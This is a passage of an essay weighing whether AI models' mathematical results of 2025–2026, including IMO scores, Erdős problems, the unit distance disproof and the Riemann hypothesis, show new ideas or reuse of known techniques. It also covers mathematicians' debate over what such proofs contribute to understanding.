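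Some correct answers had no valid argument behind them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for, reports that a public variant of the gold-medal model tried the snail problem ten times. It gave the correct answer of three on four of those tries, but its strategy was wrong each time. The strategy sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and didn't specify the snail's third attempt. A contest that marks only final answers would have given the model 40% on a problem it couldn't solve.

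Broad knowledge explained many of the models' successes. A stronger version of Grok 4 got further than earlier models on the USAMO problem related to Gabriel graphs, and Epoch AI credited this progress to background knowledge. But the model took a step that works only for finitely many points, and the problem has infinitely many.

Deep Think's results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard questions with short answers, suggest a similar pattern. The question writers had rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each question needed. Deep Think did worse on questions that needed more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24), but the creativity rating made little difference (−0.09). Epoch AI's explanation is that wide knowledge can partly replace creativity, which seems more plausible than the model being good at creativity. The ratings are rough,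 and each of the two stronger correlations accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

These assessments, now dated, found that the models of 2025 had wide knowledge but limited creativity. The models did differ, and Deep Think relied on coordinates in geometry much less than the others.

### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 RedNote, a Chinese social media company, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 42 in a test described in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by Cline, which makes a coding assistant. Cline found that a cheap open model scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

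This time the models solved Problems 3 and 6, which Burnham had treated in the forecast as the sign of something new. Evan Chen's notes on the 2026 problems show what kind of ideas the problems call for, though they don't discuss the models' proofs.

In Problem 3, the stick-cutting game, Liu Bang marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, Xiang Yu then marks up to n more, and Liu has first pick of the pieces. The task is to find the greatest total length Liu can guarantee himself. Liu's marks make at most n + 1 segments. If there are n + 1, they can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty group. Each group has a total length between 0 and 1. By the pigeonhole principle, which implies that two numbers must be close together if enough of them lie in a fixed interval, two groups differ in length by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

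Xiang drops any segments that the two groups share, imagines the groups side by side, and cuts each one wherever the other has a break. The pieces then match in pairs except for a small leftover. He halves every segment outside the groups. The players split the pairs evenly, so Liu's lead is no bigger than the leftover. Liu's best reply is to choose segments in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on, which keeps the groups' total lengths as far apart as possible. With n = 2 the segments are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and Liu can guarantee 4/7 of the stick.

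Problem 6 is about a sequence in which each term is the smallest number that is larger than the previous term and shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. If the sequence starts at 15, it continues 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45. These are the numbers from 15 onwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15, so the pattern repeats every 30. Contestants had to prove that every such sequence eventually repeats in this way. Chen's proof shows that only finitely many primes matter.

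The main step deals with a term pc, where p is a very large prime. Some small prime q divides both pc and the first term. The numbers c, qc, q²c and so on grow slowly enough that one of them falls between the first term and pc. Chen shows by induction that this number is already in the sequence. All its prime factors also divide pc, so any number that shares a factor with it also shares one with pc, and the large prime therefore adds no new restriction.

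Pigeonhole arguments and induction are among the first techniques that contestants learn, so neither solution needs a new technique. But both solutions need ideas that no solution template supplies, such as comparing two groups of segments or replacing a large prime with powers of a small one. Abstraction can also mislead solvers here. Some of the IMO's coordinators, who oversee the marking, tried to prove a version of Problem 6 that ignored the order of the numbers, but that version turned out to be false.

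The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that models can adapt known techniques to new and difficult problems. Solving five easy-to-medium problems and failing the sixth couldn't have shown that. The scores would be weaker evidence if the models had worked laboriously through cases, as AlphaProof did, or had known a published result that made a problem easy, and the marks alone can't rule out either possibility.

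### What reading the solutions adds

In 2025 even the marks were less reliable than they seemed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and consult each other to agree on marks. Scientific American reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped.

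A reader can compare a model's proof with the official solutions and check whether it cites advanced results. These details should change our forecast of how the model will do in research. A solution that relies on long, routine work suggests that the model will do well on research problems that reduce to a long but finite check. A solution that depends on an obscure theorem suggests that the model will be useful where the missing step has already been published. If the model noticed that a standard method failed and repaired it, we should expect it to succeed on open problems that experts haven't yet attacked with the right known tools, and there may be a great many of those.

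Reading proofs also has limits, because a reader may think an idea is new when it comes from a paper they haven't seen, or miss a good idea in an ugly proof. Medals are even less helpful, because the cutoff for gold depends on how well that year's teenage contestants did. Scores also can't distinguish between models that all get perfect marks, however much their research ability differs.

No contest can test the last part of the inference. Loh and his fellow coaches try to choose non-standard problems, but teenagers must be able to finish them in a few hours. A model may invent a technique at the IMO, but the problems never require it to.

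## What AI research results say about the dispute

An open problem can require a new technique, and the training data can't contain a solution nobody has found. AI models solved many open problems in 2026, so we can ask how much of each solution was already known. The successes are a biased sample, because people who try a model on hundreds of problems tend to announce only the ones it solves. But experts have read some of the proofs closely and compared them with the literature.

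### Short solutions by standard methods

Many of the early successes were with problems that Paul Erdős had posed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom now lists more than 1,000 of these on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted a proof for Problem 333 at Christmas 2025, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. The model may have recalled that solution or worked it out again, and we can't tell which from the proof alone.

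In January, a Google DeepMind team used Gemini to check 700 problems that the website listed as open. Gemini solved four and found that nine others had already been solved, but the solutions had been forgotten.

That month Tao arranged the solutions so far on a spectrum. The more of the work AI did, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. At one end, AI systems working alone had produced short solutions that largely followed a standard technique. In many of these cases, people then found a very similar result in the literature, with a similar proof. Next came AI modifications of existing solutions, such as turning a partial solution into a full one. Further along were moderately complicated and novel solutions that people had produced by working closely with AI tools, which supplied important calculations or steps. At the far end were difficult research papers that people had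 written by mostly traditional means, using AI for secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures.

A sceptic would expect this pattern, but a beginner who understood everything would also produce it. A solver that relies on stored methods does best alone when a stored method fits, and the problems a beginner solves without help are the easy ones. The classification was fair in January but out of date within months.

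### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. Erdős Problem 1196 concerns how large such sets can be, in a certain sense. In April, an amateur named Price got ChatGPT to solve it. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem first translated it into the language of probability. ChatGPT instead worked with the problem as Erdős had stated it. According to Tao, its solution still made an implicit link between whole numbers and probability.

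The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was less enthusiastic. He called the result "reasonably interesting", though he found it more interesting than the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

The specialists on this problem started with probability, and they may have been stuck on a familiar method, like Luchins's volunteers, who kept using the water-pouring method they had practised. The model didn't start with probability, so it wasn't simply retrieving the usual approach. It may still have borrowed its method from another part of number theory, so the solution is better evidence that it can choose well among known methods than that it can invent one.

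Price can't have supplied the idea, since by his own account he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions. He asks a chatbot for a proof, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until the result looks workable. He and Barreto also learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was open, so they withheld that information and presented the problem as easier than it was.

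### The unit distance problem

In April 2026 Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems to correct the impression, which some people had formed after seeing models solve the easy ones, that all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make some progress on a couple of the ten eventually. A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of the problems on the list, the unit distance conjecture.

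In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n such pairs.

We can do better by choosing a longer distance between grid points and then shrinking the whole grid until that distance becomes one unit. For example, a point one step away in one direction and two in the other is at a squared distance of 1² + 2² = 5, and each grid point has eight such points around it. The best squared distances are products of different primes that each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

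| Primes multiplied together | Squared distance | Grid points at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 32 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 32,045 | 64 |

Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours but also makes the distance longer. For the neighbours to fit, the grid needs at least roughly m points, where m is the squared distance. With four primes, each point has about m^0.40 neighbours. With the first ten suitable primes, m is about 10^15 and each point has 4,096 neighbours, or about m^0.24. The exponent keeps falling towards zero as we add primes, so Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + s) unit pairs, where s shrinks towards zero as n grows.

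Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which meant that s had to shrink to zero as the number of points grew. The best proven upper limit is much higher, with an exponent of 4/3. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements of more and more points in which s never falls below a fixed positive number. In the simplified proof that Alon and colleagues published, this number is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

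### From one number system to ever larger ones

The model's idea is easier to see if we treat the grid as a number system, where the point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi and i² = −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the point (3/5, 4/5), one unit from the origin. For each prime that splits this way, we can choose which factor to put on top, so each extra prime doubles the number of unit steps.

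A prime can split into more factors in a larger number system, which contains more roots. In the grid's system, 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i). If we add √5, 101 splits into four factors, which give two choices instead of one. If we also add √13, √17, √21 and √33, it splits into 64 factors, which give 32 choices. (Strictly, these factors are ideals, a generalisation of numbers.) So by enlarging the number system, we can get more and more unit steps from the same prime, without the ever larger primes that weakened Erdős's grid.

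Not every combination of choices gives a new unit step, so the model made up for the loss by using several primes at once. After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin, one of the commentators in Alon and colleagues, noticed that a single prime is enough if we use high powers of it.

The larger systems also have to fit in the plane. A number such as a + b√5 has a conjugate, a − b√5, and infinitely many of these numbers can lie in a small disc while their conjugates are far away. The proof therefore keeps only numbers that lie, with all their conjugates, within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. It uses systems in which every conjugate of a step of length one also has length one, so a good share of the steps stay within these limits.

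Suppose, using invented figures, that each enlargement of the system multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit pairs by 1,010. After f enlargements there are n = 1,000^f points and 1,010^f unit pairs, or about n^1.0014. The exponent stays the same however large f becomes.

This works only if the points don't thin out too quickly as the system grows. They do in most sequences of number systems, but work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s provides infinite towers of systems that avoid the problem. Number theorists already knew how to make chosen primes split at every level of such a tower, and others had used these towers to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

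Sawin explained why people had missed the combination. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it, but this gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system we pick. Someone who tried it would see no sign that the choice of system mattered, and so would have no reason to try a sequence of them. Erdős's construction works like a template with a slot for the number system, but changing only the system does not improve the bound. The model had to keep the size of the region fixed and let the system grow.

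### How large was the step?

The commentators agree that the ingredients were old. They differ over how hard it was to see that they belonged together.

Gowers tried to list the hints an expert would have needed. The first was to look for a counterexample, which he had never thought of doing because he, like most experts, believed the conjecture. The second, also generic, would lead from Erdős's grid to larger number systems. He had to ask Sawin for the third, which was to try a sequence of number systems of increasing size while keeping the prime factors bounded. Sawin thought this would help an expert a good deal but probably wouldn't turn the rest into an exercise. Gowers concluded that the hint length was fairly short, even allowing for surprise, and guessed that it was well below that of Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem about distances.

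Bloom called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, have faith in other number systems and know the relevant theory. Each condition was unlikely to be met, and few people would have met all four. Bloom credited the model's success to patience and wide technical knowledge.

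Shankar gave the model more credit. He thought the proof showed that models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. He had read the model's chain of thought, which moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and then worked out the crucial one methodically. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Even someone who knows roughly what to do must decide how large the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to require, and these choices interact.

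Wood believes that experts like the commentators would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on the search as they did on the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Wood's imaginary team already has Gowers's first hint, because she tells its members to look for a counterexample, and it has the right specialists to make the second hint easy. Shankar describes what the model did without either hint. The real disagreement is about the third hint, and one piece of evidence is Tsimerman's own search for a counterexample, which he made at a colleague's suggestion. He kept to number systems of limited size because the idea of letting them grow put him off, so an expert who had roughly the first two hints stopped just short of the third. He worked on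 the problem only briefly, and a team might have pressed on, but his attempt suggests that the hints on Gowers's list were harder to think of than they look in hindsight.

I don't think the disproof can plausibly be called template reuse, because the obvious template fails and the model had to change what grows and what stays fixed. The model did rely on known techniques, so the disproof isn't evidence that models can invent new ones. The proof also doesn't look like a polished argument recalled from memory, because it used delicate control over several primes, which the commentators later found unnecessary.

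The idea also proved useful for another problem, Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 (1, 2, 4 and so on) have 19 products and 55 sums. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three colleagues used techniques related to the model's to disprove a version of the conjecture for real numbers. The version for whole numbers is still open. People could therefore adapt the model's idea to a different problem, as they would any other new technique.

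### A second system takes the same route

If a well-read solver could have found the idea fairly easily, other models should be able to find it too. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stellar Colosseum* with a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in parallel. Some copies propose strategies, others look for flaws in them, and others combine the surviving ideas with the objections. The system starts writing a proof only when one strategy is specific enough to break into parts.

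After 15 rounds of exploration, the AI system produced a 22-page draft based on towers of number systems. According to Lin and colleagues, the draft has the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. They describe it as an attempt to prove a bound with a fixed positive exponent, which is a weaker claim than saying it contains a complete, checked proof.

The team ran this test after OpenAI's result was public. They disabled internet access, which stopped the model from looking up the answer but couldn't remove anything it had learned in training. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, so its training data probably didn't include the proof. But the researchers knew the answer, which could have influenced how they posed the problem or when they stopped. A cleaner test would be run by someone who didn't know whether the conjecture was true.

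Even so, the result supports Gowers's view that there were few hints. It also resembles Schapiro and colleagues' finding that different models often arrived at similar ideas when asked for inventions. An idea that was new to specialists in geometry may be one of the more likely ideas for a solver to reach if it knows algebraic number theory and tries everything. The rediscovery took a great deal of computation, though, so the idea is likely only in the sense that a long search can find it.

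### Testing Gowers's prediction

Gowers at first misunderstood the news from OpenAI and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

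A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, appeared in July. The conjecture concerns maps that send a point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian is a determinant that measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map must have a polynomial inverse. A counterexample has to send two different points to the same place, so anyone can check it by computing the determinant and substituting the two points. Lin and colleagues list work on the conjecture among the results that Anthropic's Claude assisted with. Gowers found this kind of success easiest to explain, because a counterexample can be simple to verify and reveal little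 about how anyone found it.

Gowers singled out two of the ten results OpenAI released in August. One was the first known group that isn't sofic, which is roughly a system of symmetries that shufflings of finite sets can't approximate. He described this problem as one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The other concerns colouring every pair of people in a group with one of k colours. With two colours, six is the smallest group size that guarantees three people whose pairs all have the same colour. The model proved that, as k increases, this size grows faster than any fixed number to the power k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

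Both results, like the unit distance disproof, show that something exists, whether a strange group or a clever colouring. Gowers pointed out that models could by then also prove difficult statements, so an explanation based only on counterexamples was already inadequate. He still doubted that models were better than people at every part of mathematics. If they were, he argued, they would have produced a flood of results, since they work so much faster.

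In September, the fluids specialist Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down in a finite time if an outside force acts on it. The next day, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit for the construction in his result to ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in a good idea from a model, and he felt that this credit to earlier work vindicated his view.

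By 2026, one person with a single prompt could sometimes get a model to solve a real research problem. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Mathematics and AI* that this worked on difficult problems, including some she had tried and failed to solve herself. She thinks a key reason is that the models have absorbed all past work in mathematics, which no human mathematician can do.

All of these are successes that people chose to report. The First Proof project avoids much of that bias by fixing its problems in advance. Working mathematicians contribute research problems they have already solved, and keep the solutions off the internet until the models have tried the problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second batch, in which the organisers tested four AI systems publicly available in late May on ten problems. Expert referees judged that at least one system had solved seven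 of the ten with at most minor revisions needed, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Recall of a specific problem can't explain this result, but the solutions may still have relied on known techniques, as most research papers do.

### New constructions and old ones

In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to satisfy many simple rules at once. Suppose a, b and c can each take a value from 0 to 3, with 0 coming after 3. The rules are that b is one more than a, c is one more than b, and a is one more than c. Following the rules from a back to a adds 3, but only a multiple of 4 would return a to its original value, so no choice satisfies all three. The choice 0, 1, 2 satisfies two of them.

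If some choice satisfies every rule, we can easily find it by trying each value for one variable and letting the rules determine the others. The conjecture is that in games where the best choice satisfies nearly all the rules, if the variables can take enough values, finding a choice that satisfies even a small fraction of the rules is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

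According to Scott Aaronson's October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is the clearest testimony that a model has done more than recombine known techniques. Her years on the problem make her less likely than most readers to mistake a borrowed idea for a new one. If she is right, the strong claim that models can only reuse what they have stored is false, at least for constructions.

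Then in November, mathematicians used AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, locates the zeros of a function that controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Most experts believed it and many had tried to prove it. That rules out one explanation given for the unit distance result, that experts believed the wrong answer and so looked in the wrong direction. On Gowers's measure, a proof that so many experts failed to find must need either a long list of hints or a very long piece of work after the hints. Either would be hard to dismiss, but the difficulty of the problem doesn't tell us which one this proof needed, and only the long piece of work would fit the sceptic's picture of a tireless solver using known methods.

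These two results are enough for me to count Gowers's prediction as correct, about six months after he made it.

Some of the autumn's successes did not involve a new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists want to know which solutions have coordinates that can be written as fractions. One of them is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another such solution. We can generate infinitely many by continuing to draw lines through known solutions. The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of independent starting points of this kind needed to reach all the fractional solutions. This curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough.

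Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which starts with a family of curves that all have high rank and searches it for curves with even higher rank. Quanta Magazine covered the searches in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and searching for longer can't settle the question.

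The rank records fit Tao's January description of AI working within a standard technique, and they came in the same autumn as the proof that Moshkovitz found so original. Sceptics who cite the records and enthusiasts who cite the proof are both describing current models accurately, so we can't tell from the word "solved" whether a particular result came from a standard technique or an original idea.

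### From skill to purpose

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on 11 September 2026, and Tao posted it on his blog. They accept that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. But they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding.

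Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for mathematical insight, because a mathematician who solved one almost always had a new idea, which others studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Tao explained in his lecture that the goals of mathematics used to advance together in this way, so people could pursue one and trust that the rest would follow. If AI companies focus only on solving problems, they can achieve that goal without advancing the others. Tao cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

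The medallists' argument has the same form as the one about contest scores, since a link that holds among people may not hold for models. But the medallists are concerned with what a correct solution does for other people, whereas the dispute over templates is about what it shows about the solver. Even if every AI proof were brilliant, the medallists would still object if nobody learned anything from the proofs. Tao explicitly separated the two questions by asking his audience to assume that AI would soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then discussing what mathematicians should want.

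He divided mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting the community to digest it, and building it into the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two much more than the last two. He also worried that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. An AI-written proof may present routine and hard steps as though they were equally easy.

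In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. He distinguished mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding from those who seek understanding to solve problems. He placed himself nearer the second group and didn't want to suggest that its members had the wrong temperament.

His own example nevertheless shows what the medallists fear losing. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at differences between successive cubes. From 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 he would have got 7, 19, 37, 61, then 12, 18, 24, then 6, 6. He discovered that for nth powers the repeated differences eventually settle at n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He never got near a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later, a benefit he wouldn't have got from a model's finished proof.

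Other mathematicians disagree about what understanding requires. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that the standard has always changed. Mathematicians accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any individual. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in much the same way. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers without understanding are less useful than they seem, because people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, much as mathematicians have for new proofs.

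Whether a proof teaches mathematicians something is a separate question from whether it reuses a template. Bloom asked whether the unit distance disproof had taught geometers anything, and gave a qualified yes. It showed that number theory has more to offer them than they had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Much of that benefit came after people had simplified the model's argument and related it to earlier work. A completely original proof that nobody could follow might teach less than this one, and a routine application of a known technique might teach a great deal to readers in a field that had never used it.

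Tao's suggested rule for publication applies to both kinds of proof. He thinks authors who can't give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified every step.
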